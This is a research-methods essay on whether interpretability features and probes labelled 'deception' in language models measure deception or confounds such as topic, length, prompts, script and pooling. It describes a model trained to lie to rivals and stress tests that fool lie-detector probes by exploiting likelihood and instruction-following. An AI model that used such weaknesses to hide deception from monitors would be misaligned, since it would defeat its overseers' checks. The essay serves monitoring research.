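**Words.** Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, identified 112 "deception features" in the transcoders of Qwen3-4B. Their prompts gave the model a random key, told it the key had to stay hidden, and then asked for the key. To find the features, they traced the influence of words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" through the model to its answer. The two most connected features were labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information".

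Lim and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive whenever the model did not reveal the key, so a plain refusal would count as deceptive. Weakening the two features made the model reveal the key in every case where it had withheld it, compared with 45.8% for other pairs of frequent features. This is good evidence that the features affect whether the model keeps a secret, but weakening a feature for secrecy would have the same effect, even if that feature did not represent deception.

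**Sentiment and length.** In some collections of human lies, sentiment and length are confounded with deception. Velutharambath and colleagues studied 2,500 opinions on subjects such as euthanasia and cannabis, and found that truthful texts tended to be longer and to use "I" and "we" more, while deceptive ones were more negative in tone. The correlations were weak, but a feature for negative tone could still show a real difference between the truthful and deceptive texts even if it had nothing to do with deception.

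Length matters partly because some features track position. In GPT-2 Small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found one feature that activates more strongly as the text goes on and one that activates less strongly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found features that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. If the deceptive texts are longer and the researcher records each feature's highest activation, a feature that rises with position will rank high.

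**Prompts.** Researchers who collect lies by telling a model to lie usually use different prompts for the lies and the truthful answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares SAE features under truthful and deceptive instructions and calls the ones that change most "deception-associated features". Some are active almost only under one kind of instruction. These may respond to lying, to the request to lie, or just to the wording of the request.

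*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge whether a statement was true changed the direction that a truth probe learned. Two control prompts of the same length also changed the direction, but by less.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a complete confound. In his game, a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. He calls this "perfect aliasing". On a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to rivals, such probes had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, although they also had about twice as many examples.

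With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe that tracked the required answer would score near zero. The score of 0.006 therefore may not mean that the model had hidden the truth.

Chat models are trained to be honest, so they usually give a true answer a higher probability than a false one, and likelihood can pass for truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) made false answers more likely than true ones by giving Llama 3.3 70B examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers. Three earlier probes still separated true from false answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98, but the AUROCs of two others fell to 0.59 and 0.40.

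Instruction-following was a more serious confound in the same study. For example, the researchers asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The first is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while the second is wrong but follows it. Every earlier probe scored below 0.4 on this test except one, whose scores were reversed on several of the tests. Most of the probes had apparently learned to treat following instructions as a sign of truth.

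**Language and script.** Serbian is useful for testing the effect of script because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) converts text exactly from one to the other, which changes the script but keeps every word the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies this method to Gemma 3 27B. On average, 73% of the features active on at least one version of the text were active on both. Translating a sentence into another language changed the active features more.

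The same study compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases, which differ in script, language and wording. It concludes that SAE features appear to encode meaning that largely survives these differences. This is evidence against the view that features mostly respond to surface cues. It is less helpful for telling whether a feature responds to deception or to the topic of fraud, because a text's topic also survives translation.

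### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that SAE features naturally represent topics. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each word as a sample from one of them. They adapt it to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole documents. In their version, an embedding is the sum of many contributions plus noise. Each contribution belongs to one topic, points roughly in that topic's direction, and has a random strength.

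Given an embedding D, the task is to find the most probable strength aᵢ of each topic. Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions: the contributions are very many and very small, each points exactly in its topic's direction, and the total strengths of different topics are independent. With a suitable choice of prior probabilities, the most probable strengths are those that minimise

‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

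The columns of W are the topic directions, σ² is the variance of the noise, and β is a constant. This expression has the same form as the training objective of an SAE with an L1 penalty. Girrbach and Akata conclude that a feature is better understood as a theme that combines with others than as a separate mechanism for controlling a model.

They also used five text datasets to test how well SAE features work as topics. They gave a language model five words from one topic and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time for topics built from SAE features and 45% for the best of eight other methods. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

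The experiments show that SAEs can find coherent topics, but the derivation does not show that their features must be topics. It would give the same formula if we called the directions "intentions" instead of "topics". The experiments also used embeddings of whole documents, where topic is likely to be prominent, instead of a language model's activations at single tokens. Girrbach and Akata described each feature by the words associated with it, which favours thematic readings. They acknowledge that embeddings also contain information about sentiment, length and style.

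Even so, a researcher who finds a feature that responds to deceptive texts about fraud should treat "fraud" as a serious alternative to "deception".

### How the corpus changes a unit's apparent meaning

BERT's neuron 221 seemed to respond to song meanings in one collection of texts and to dated events in another. This was not unusual, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections for each neuron they examined.

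They attributed this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier could tell from the activations which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences that most activate a neuron therefore tend to come from the same part of the region and resemble one another, even if the neuron has no single meaning. This would also explain why random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons.

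Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that keep their meaning across all text from those that have a meaning only within one dataset. Their 2021 results concern neurons, so they don't show how common the second kind is among SAE features. Researchers developed SAEs partly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

An SAE feature's label depends on which texts were used to write it. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests features by placing candidate words in short, controlled templates. One feature responded strongly to "endforeach", a PHP keyword, with activations between 23.4 and 32.5. The word did not appear in any of the feature's available examples on Neuronpedia, so a label based on those examples would probably have missed it.

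### When a cue belongs to the concept

Some cues are arguably part of the concept rather than confounds. Ma and colleagues accept that particular words can be part of how reasoning is expressed. A feature that responds to "therefore" may be detecting part of an argument, and removing every such word from the test could remove some of the reasoning too.

Whether words like "fraud" and "liar" are a nuisance in a test for deception depends on how the researcher defines the category. A feature for the vocabulary of deceit should respond to them, but they are a nuisance if the category is lies told to the reader. The philosophers' definitions of lying don't require particular words, and a lie is still a lie when the liar rephrases it.

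Coders can check whether a cue is part of the concept of lying by removing it from a lie and adding it to an honest text. "Honestly, I never saw the letter" is still a lie without "Honestly" if the speaker saw it, and "The soup is good" is still sincere with "Honestly" added if the speaker likes the soup. Neither edit changes the label, so the word is not part of the concept.

Other cues are harder to separate from the target. Klein compared two possible nuisances, negation and first-person words, in product reviews where the target was negative sentiment. Negation, such as "not" or "never", appeared in 64% of negative reviews but only 30% of positive ones. First-person words appeared in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. A writer can usually add or remove "I" without changing the opinion, but replacing "not good" with "bad" to remove a negation may also make the criticism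 stronger. Two language models checked a sample of edits that had already passed Klein's filters. They flagged 12% to 22% of the negation edits as faulty, mostly because the opinion, its strength or a fact had changed, compared with 2% to 14% of the first-person edits. A feature that responds to a faulty negation edit may therefore be responding to a change in sentiment, as it should.

A cue can also be an effect of lying without being part of it. If liars avoid "I" to distance themselves from what they say, its absence is some evidence of a lie. But Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars used fewer first-person pronouns in individualistic cultures and more in collectivist ones. A feature that tracks missing first-person pronouns might help detect lies in the first setting but would mislead in the second.

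Whether the features that Lim and colleagues found are a good measure of deception depends on how deception is defined. Lim and colleagues define it as intentionally withholding information on a user's explicit instructions. Secrecy is part of that concept, so a feature for secrets is a reasonable measure of it. The same feature might not respond at all to a fake hotel review, which is deceptive but doesn't involve keeping a secret.

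## Writing the comparison texts

A researcher can control for many confounds before running the model by writing deceptive and honest texts that match in topic, wording and style.

### Crossing deception with topic

The first step is to list rival explanations of what the feature means. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) advise researchers who study deception and similar behaviour in AI to write down two to five rival explanations in advance, along with the lookalikes that their definition excludes. For a feature labelled "deception", the list might contain the topic of money, bad outcomes, false statements of any kind, sarcasm and make-believe.

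The researcher then uses a crossed design, in which every value of the target property appears with every value of the rival property most likely to be confused with it. If the target is deception and the rival is money, the set needs equal numbers of lies about money, honest texts about money, lies about other topics and honest texts about other topics. The topic of a text then doesn't predict whether it is deceptive.

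Crossing every nuisance variable is rarely practical, because each two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations. Deception and five such variables make 64 kinds of text, or 1,280 texts with 20 of each kind. It is usually better to cross one or two nuisance variables and keep the others constant. For example, von Klinski and colleagues used the same persona prompt for true and false answers, because the prompt would otherwise have revealed the label.

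Even in a crossed set, the lies might be longer or more emotional than the honest texts. Minimal pairs, two texts that differ in only one property, prevent this. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer but keeping the surface quirks. In one sentence about an astronaut's career, they replaced "once she was picked" with "before she was picked", which reverses the order of events. For many of the datasets, one person produced roughly 1,000 examples in about a week.

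Gardner and colleagues advise against checking a model's output while writing the edits, because the texts would come to reflect that model's quirks. The same advice applies to testing features, because a researcher who looks at the activation after each sentence will tend to keep the sentences that give the expected result.

Minimal pairs for deception also have to establish what the speaker knows before she speaks. "They did very well" can be honest or a lie, depending on what she knows, and in a model that generates text from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the evidence lies outside the text, as with a fake hotel review, the honest and deceptive versions can be identical, and every feature will then have the same activation on both.

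### A small deception set

The ten texts below cross lies and honest statements with two topics, shares and roses, and add three other versions of each.

| Version | Shares | Roses | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Omar asked how the shares had done. Nina knew that they had fallen, and she wanted him to believe her. "They did very well," she said. | Omar asked how the roses had done. Nina knew that they had died, and she wanted him to believe her. "They did very well," she said. | (the target) |
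| Honest | Omar asked how the shares had done. Nina knew that they had risen, and she wanted him to believe her. "They did very well," she said. | Omar asked how the roses had done. Nina knew that they had bloomed, and she wanted him to believe her. "They did very well," she said. | The feature responds to the topic, to Nina's answer or to her wish to be believed. |
| Mistaken | Omar asked how the shares had done. Nina wrongly thought that they had risen, and she wanted him to believe her. "They did very well," she said. | Omar asked how the roses had done. Nina wrongly thought that they had bloomed, and she wanted him to believe her. "They did very well," she said. | The feature responds to false statements. |
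| Sarcastic | Omar asked how the shares had done. Nina knew that they had fallen, and she rolled her eyes so that he would know it too. "They did very well," she said. | Omar asked how the roses had done. Nina knew that they had died, and she rolled her eyes so that he would know it too. "They did very well," she said. | The feature responds when someone's words contradict what she knows. |
| Fictional | On stage, Omar asked how the shares had done. Nina knew that the real ones had fallen, but in the play they had risen. "They did very well," she said. | On stage, Omar asked how the roses had done. Nina knew that the real ones had died, but in the play they had bloomed. "They did very well," she said. | The feature responds to make-believe. |

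All ten texts end with the same six words, so any difference in activation on those words must come from what precedes them. A feature active on the lie about shares but not on the lie about roses probably has more to do with finance than with deception. If it is active on both the lies and the mistaken versions, it may track falsehood. If it is active on the lies, the sarcasm and the plays, it may only respond to the mismatch between "fallen" and "did very well".

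Lying is still confounded with bad outcomes, because something bad has happened in both lies and something good has happened in both honest texts. The researcher can fix this by adding pairs in which Nina answers "They did very badly". In these pairs, she is lying if the shares rose and honest if they fell, so good and bad outcomes become equally common in both the lies and the honest texts.

In this set, a narrator reveals that Nina is lying, so the set tests whether a feature responds to a character's lie inside a story. A good result would not show that the feature also responds to a lie told to the reader or to the model's own lies. Ten texts with the same two people are also far too few. A usable set needs dozens of such families, with different people, subjects and answers.

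### Near misses

The mistaken, sarcastic and fictional versions are near misses, which resemble the category on the surface but lack its defining property. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of texts that activate the feature. They consider the evidence stronger if the label also predicts how the feature behaves on near misses, which they call hard negatives.

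Fiction is worth including because Natarajan and colleagues' general honesty probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction writing. Gupta and colleagues made near misses for probes by keeping a deceptive line and changing the situation around it. In one, an actor rehearsing a scene recites a student's false excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, a model translates or paraphrases someone else's lie, plays a game of "wrong answers only", or speaks as a medieval peasant who believes in evil spirits.

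Near-miss texts need checking one by one. In one example, a model playing an alien was supposed to say something false out of ignorance, but it correctly named Russia as the largest country. Because the statement is true, the text can't show whether a probe confuses falsehood with deception.

### Paraphrases and placebo edits

A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. The researcher might rewrite Nina's lie so that she "was aware that the shares had dropped and hoped he would take her word for it". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* calls this a construct-preserving edit, as opposed to a construct-changing one, such as replacing "fallen" with "risen". A deception feature should stay active after the paraphrase but not after the construct-changing edit.

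Whether a paraphrase is a fair test depends on the feature's label. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced. If a feature stops activating when "fraud" is changed to "swindle", that counts against the label "deception" but not against the label "the word *fraud*".

Almost any edit will change a feature's activation a little. To measure this effect, the researcher could make a placebo edit, which changes neither the target nor the nuisance, such as renaming Omar or replacing "asked" with "wanted to know". If turning an honest text into a lie raises the activation by 0.8, but renaming Omar raises it by 0.7, the first result is little evidence that the feature responds to lying.

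Klein's placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms. In his restaurant reviews, they changed less of the text than the real edits did, so they may have understated how much any rewrite as large as the real edits would move the score. A placebo should therefore change about as many words as the edit it is compared with.

### Authors, splits and readers

Writers' habits show up in their texts. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset of sentence pairs in which "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appeared when the sentences contradicted each other, but almost never when one followed from the other, though the words had no special connection with logic. If one person writes the lies and another the honest texts, a feature may respond to similar habits. The same person should therefore write every version in a family, and the families should cover different topics and formats, such as letters,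 chat messages and advertisements.

Researchers usually need a development set for choosing features and settings, and a test set that they don't use until the end. Each family of texts should go entirely into one set. If Nina's lie about the shares is in the development set and its honest twin is in the test set, the researcher has already seen most of the test text. Klein kept each restaurant review together with all its edited versions for this reason.

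A reader who doesn't know what was meant to change should then compare each edited text with its original. Klein gave pairs of texts to two language models in random order, without indicating which text he had edited or how. The models checked whether the target and the nuisance had stayed the same and reported any other change in meaning. He also planted errors to test them. One model accepted 58% to 68% of the edits that had made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, which is a good reason to use more than one reader.

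A program can catch simpler faults. The rewriting procedure in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) discards a text if, for example, it is less than 0.75 or more than 1.30 times as long as the original. For the texts about Nina, a program could check that the last sentence is unchanged and that no version contains a word such as "lie".

### The Serbian study

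Sripad Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses a crossed design on a larger scale. Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel writing that already had professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Each sentence appears in four variants: English, Russian in Cyrillic, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each variant has three conditions: the original, a paraphrase, and an unrelated sentence within three words of the original's length. This gives 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts.

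A language model wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian and Russian. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural, and corrected those that didn't. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases without changes, 90.7% of the Russian ones and 70.7% of the Serbian ones. If the two speakers corrected a sentence differently, its index number determined which correction was used, under a rule that Karne had set before seeing any corrections. Unlike Klein's judges, these speakers knew which sentence was the paraphrase.

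Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at each text's last token. The table shows the number of features active on both of two texts as a share of those active on at least one, averaged over all layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
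| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

The last two rows are the most informative. A sentence's features overlap three times as much with those of its Russian paraphrase as with those of an unrelated sentence. Shared content must account for most of the difference, but that content includes topic, names and numbers, so comparing the sentence with a different claim about the same topic would be a stricter test.

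Language and script are not fully crossed, because English appears only in Latin letters and Russian only in Cyrillic. Karne could have added Russian in Latin letters, but Russian is rarely written that way in training data, so the added texts would have differed in familiarity as well as script.

Karne then tested the labels of individual features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on those versions, at the shallowest and deepest of the four layers tested.

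| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian versions about four times as often as on English rewordings with the same meaning. But this test assumes that the sentence contains the concept named in the label. Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand and found the concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, and clearly present in 42%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. This shows that the feature is inconsistent, but it is little evidence that the feature failed to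 detect emergency preparedness.

The test also assumes that a feature for some content is active at the last token, but it might be active only on an earlier word. Because Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian, the comparison favours those two languages. Karne accepts that this may overstate the gap between languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used to select the features.

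A researcher who tests a "deception" feature this way should first have coders confirm that each sentence contains deception, because an inactive feature counts as a miss only if deception is present.

### Contrasting stories in CE-Bench

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) took a looser approach to building contrasts for SAEs. They chose 1,000 subjects and had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories, five for each subject. The model first described the subject in its "high, extreme form" and then its "exact opposite" without using the subject's name. It wrote a story from the first description, then rewrote the story to fit the second.

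For the subject "computer", the first story is about the Apex Computer, which maps the world's weather and designs molecules. The second is about the Null Device, which sits in a dusty corner and can't add two numbers. The same model wrote both, and both are short stories about a machine, so author and genre are well controlled, but wording and mood are not. The Null Device story uses "no", "not" or "nor" eight times, and the Apex Computer story uses them only once. A feature for negation, failure or gloom could therefore separate the two stories just as well as a feature for computing could.

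This matters less for scoring whole SAEs, which was Gulko and colleagues' aim. Part of their score is the largest difference any feature shows between the two stories, whatever that feature means. The final scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability scores. But the pairs differ in more than the "targeted semantic attribute", contrary to the paper's description, and a researcher shouldn't use them to name a feature.

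A similar prompt for deception would probably produce one story about a scheming villain and another about a saint. The saint's story might also contain a lot of talk about honesty and trust, unlike a story in which nobody happens to lie. Nina's honest answer about the shares is a better comparison because it involves no deception and doesn't make honesty a theme.

### When an edit changes too much

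Other properties besides negation are also hard to change alone. Klein found that removing the first person from "the worst movie I have ever seen" leaves "the worst movie ever seen", which is a broader claim. When he replaced the name of one social group with another in online comments, he often changed what the comment claimed about the group. Deception is hard to isolate too, because turning a lie into an honest statement requires changing what the speaker says, knows or intends. Changing the topic of a lie can also change how much harm it does.

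*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes two kinds of error in a rewrite that should change only a nuisance. The rewrite may accidentally change the target, or it may make some other unintended change. Suppose an editor changes the subject of Nina's lie from shares to roses. If the new version leaves it unclear whether she knows the roses have died, the edit has changed the target. If it also makes her speak more formally, it has introduced a new nuisance. Readers need to check for both, because asking only about deception would not reveal the change in tone.

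Language models asked to change one property of a text often change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, even when they had asked it to change only something else, such as sentiment. They were studying reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers, and they addressed the problem by rewriting each text twice.

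To apply the method to a feature, suppose the feature's activation is 1 on an honest text that a person wrote. A language model rewrites the text as a lie, and the activation rises to 4. The model then rewrites the lie as an honest text, and the activation falls to 3. Comparing the lie with the original suggests that deception adds 3 to the activation. Comparing the two rewritten texts suggests that deception adds only 1 and the model's style adds the other 2.

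Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the target. The second condition can fail for an SAE feature because ReLU turns negative values into zero. Suppose the weighted sum plus bias is −2 for a person's honest text, and deception and the model's style each add 1.5. A person's lie and the model's honest text are then both at −0.5, so the feature is inactive on them, but its activation on the model's lie is 1. The double rewrite would give deception an effect of 1, even though the feature never responds to lies that people write. Some of the texts should therefore come from people.

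### Natural and constructed texts

Constructed texts are useful for ruling out rival explanations, but they differ from ordinary language. Few real conversations include a narrator who explains what the speaker knows and wants, and a feature might respond to Nina's lie only because of that explanation. Closely matched pairs also test few differences, because the writer can include only those he or she has thought of. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that sets of such pairs can show where a model fails but can't confirm that it has the right concept.

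Natural texts cover more of the ways people deceive, including ones a researcher would never invent. But they come with confounds, and reliable records of what the author believed are scarce.

Some comparison texts are a compromise between natural and controlled writing. Klein's restaurant reviews were real ones that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. For deception, a researcher could use Velutharambath and colleagues' collection of paired arguments for and against a claim. The same person wrote both arguments in each pair in their own words, though they may not have felt that they were lying.

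Starting with constructed texts makes sense because a few days of writing may be enough to rule out a label. If the feature passes, researchers can use natural texts to check whether it also responds to lies that nobody wrote for the test. If it separates natural lies from honest texts but fails on the minimal pairs, the most likely explanation is a confound in the natural texts, though the pairs may also be too artificial to activate it. If it passes on the pairs but not on natural lies, the label should be narrower, perhaps "stories in which a character lies".

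## Measuring the feature's response

Once the language model has processed a text, the researcher has one activation value for the feature at every token. To compare deceptive texts with honest ones, the researcher usually turns these values into one number per text, which is called pooling. The choice of pooling method can create or hide a difference between the groups.

### Which tokens count

In the stories about Nina, the tokens to measure are the six closing words, which are the same in every version. If the score also covered the earlier words, a feature for losses could separate the versions just by responding to "fallen". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the chosen tokens a detection mask. When the model itself tells the lie, the mask should cover its answer but not any instruction to lie.

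The mask should also leave out the first position, where many models have the same special marker for every text. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules for probes on a model's activations, and probes that used only the first position did no better than chance.

Padding, the filler that software adds to make texts in a batch equally long, can also distort the measurement. *No Training Required* (2019), which concerns older sentence encoders, reports that including padding when taking the maximum changed the values for some sentences. In several datasets, this happened much more often in one class than in the other.

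### Maximum, mean and last token

Suppose a lie is 10 tokens long, and the feature has an activation of 5 on one of them and zero on the rest. The table shows the text's score under four pooling rules, with and without 90 harmless tokens after the lie.

| Pooling rule | Lie alone | Lie and 90 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.05 |

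The mean falls to a tenth of its value even though the lie is unchanged. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging diluted the signal when the harmful part of a long prompt was short. They had more success using the highest token score, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

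Dilution also affects minimal pairs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ only in their last token. The model's activations are identical up to that token, so the difference between the two means is the last-token difference divided by the length of the text. The texts were about 20 tokens long in one dataset and 195 in another, so the same last-token difference would look about ten times smaller in the second.

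The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text gives the feature more chances to fire. If a feature fires at random on 1% of tokens, it will fire at least once in 18% of 20-token texts and in 87% of 200-token texts. If the lies are longer than the honest texts, that feature will seem to detect lies. A sum, which *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) uses, also grows with length if the feature fires at all on ordinary words.

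The activation on the last token does not depend on length in this way, and the model has processed the whole text by then. But that activation may depend more on how the text ends than on the rest of it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an SAE feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's in a space.

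No way of summarizing activations across tokens is best for every task. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), one model's last-token activations gave 34% accuracy on a banking task, while averaging across tokens gave 85%. At predicting the next token, the last token gave 91% and the average 54%. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content. For SAE features, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the maximum beat the last token at detecting answers a model had made up.

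The choice of texts can affect AUROC more than the pooling rule does. Averaged over 17 concepts and three models, AUROC was 0.780 for Agarwal's best rule, 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. But the average across the rules was 0.94 for "bureaucratic" writing, where the positive texts were US bills and the negative texts were Yelp reviews, and 0.41 for "hedging", where the negative texts were the positive passages with their hedging words removed.

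Agarwal attributes the low scores to how the models represent such concepts. Scores this far below 0.5 could also arise if pairs were split between the training and test data. A probe that has learned to label one passage as hedged would tend to mislabel its near copy as hedged too.

The maximum activation is a sensible main measure for a feature that may respond to only a few words of a lie, provided that the deceptive and honest texts are equally long. For this reason, Agarwal kept the length of each rewritten passage within 25 tokens of the original's.

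### Encoding before averaging

A researcher who uses the mean can average before or after the SAE's encoder, and the order matters because ReLU turns negative values into zero. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the feature's pre-activation (its weighted sum plus bias) is +4 on one and −4 on the other. Encoding each token first gives activations of 4 and 0, with a mean of 2. Averaging the model's activations first gives a pre-activation of 0, so the feature's activation is also 0.

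With ReLU, averaging the token activations before encoding them never gives a higher value than encoding each token and then averaging, and it can give zero for a feature that fires on only a few tokens. If the pre-activation is +4 on one token and −1 on nine others, encoding first gives a mean of 0.4. Averaging first gives a pre-activation of −0.5, so the feature appears inactive. In SAEs that switch a feature on only above some positive threshold, averaging first can give a value that is too low or too high. If the threshold is 1 and the pre-activations on two tokens are 3 and 0.9, encoding first gives 1.5 and averaging first gives 1.95.

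An average over many tokens also differs from the single-token activations used to train most SAEs, so averaging first makes more sense with an SAE trained on averages. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In one of these SAEs, 34.8% of randomly sampled features had a stable meaning that no simple surface rule explained, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary SAE. With cue words removed, the same SAE detected 66% of passages in which a writer changes course, while two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

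### When the feature counts as on

Some measures need a yes or no for each text, so the researcher has to choose an activation threshold above which the feature counts as on. Zero is the simplest choice. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) take each feature's maximum over a document, convert it to a yes or no, and compare how often the feature fires in different collections. With a threshold of zero, an activation of 0.1 counts as much as one of 10, and a feature may be on in nearly every long document.

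A higher threshold avoids this, but trying several thresholds adds to the search. *MAxBench* (2026) gives each SAE feature its best score over nine thresholds, which would make 589,824 combinations for 65,536 features. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the best score will usually be too high, so the threshold is another setting to choose on the development texts.

### What each measure hides

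The next table compares two invented features on equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts. The "rare" feature has an activation of 10 on a fifth of the deceptive texts and zero on all the other texts. The "faint" feature averages 0.2 on deceptive texts and 0.1 on honest ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each group. A feature counts as on when its activation is above zero.

| Measure | Rare feature | Faint feature |
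|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Cohen's d | 0.71 | 10 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 20% | 100% |

Precision is the share of feature-activating texts that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive texts that activate the feature. The sensitivity score that Tian and colleagues use is a kind of recall that takes little account of how strongly the feature fires.

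The difference in means favours features with large activations, and some features have larger activations regardless of what they represent. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) therefore converts each feature's activations to z-scores, which count standard deviations from that feature's mean, before ranking the features. Cohen's d makes a similar correction, but it depends on how varied the texts are. The faint feature's d of 10 would shrink in a more varied collection, even if the difference in means stayed at 0.1.

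AUROC counts a tie as half, so the rare feature scores only 0.60, even though it never fires on an honest text and might be an excellent detector of one kind of lie. AUROC also depends on which texts are in the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

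Precision and recall depend on the threshold. Raising the faint feature's threshold from zero to 0.15 would increase its precision from 50% to almost 100%. Each measure can be misleading in a different way, so it is best to report several and plot the activations of both groups.

### Why a good AUROC can go with mostly false alarms

A test set usually contains as many deceptive texts as honest ones, but in ordinary use lies may be rare. Precision depends on how rare:

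precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the share of honest texts that activate the feature, and p is the share of all texts that are deceptive. If the activations for honest and deceptive texts were each normally distributed with the same spread, a feature with an AUROC of 0.95 could have 80% recall with f at about 7%. In a test where half the texts are deceptive, its precision would be 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.07), or 92%.

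Now suppose that only 100 of 10,000 texts are deceptive. The feature fires on 80 of those and on 693 of the 9,900 honest texts. Its precision is 80 / 773, or about 10%, although its AUROC and recall haven't changed. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it could fire on only about 0.8% of honest texts.

A feature labeled "deception" that did well in a balanced test may still fire mostly on honest text in a large corpus, where honest text is much more common than deceptive text.

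### The crime and gardening example

None of these measures removes a confound. Suppose a feature has the following mean activations.

| | Crime | Gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Honest | 5.6 | 0.2 |

If 90% of the deceptive texts and 10% of the honest ones concern crime, the group means are:

- Deceptive: 0.9 × 6.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 5.46
- Honest: 0.1 × 5.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.74

The mean activation for deceptive texts is more than seven times the mean for honest ones. But within each topic, deception raises the activation by only 0.4, while changing the topic from gardening to crime raises it by 5.4. Deception therefore accounts for only 0.4 of the 4.72 gap between the group means. Topic accounts for the other 4.32, or 92%, because the share of crime texts is 0.8 higher in the deceptive group, and 0.8 × 5.4 = 4.32.

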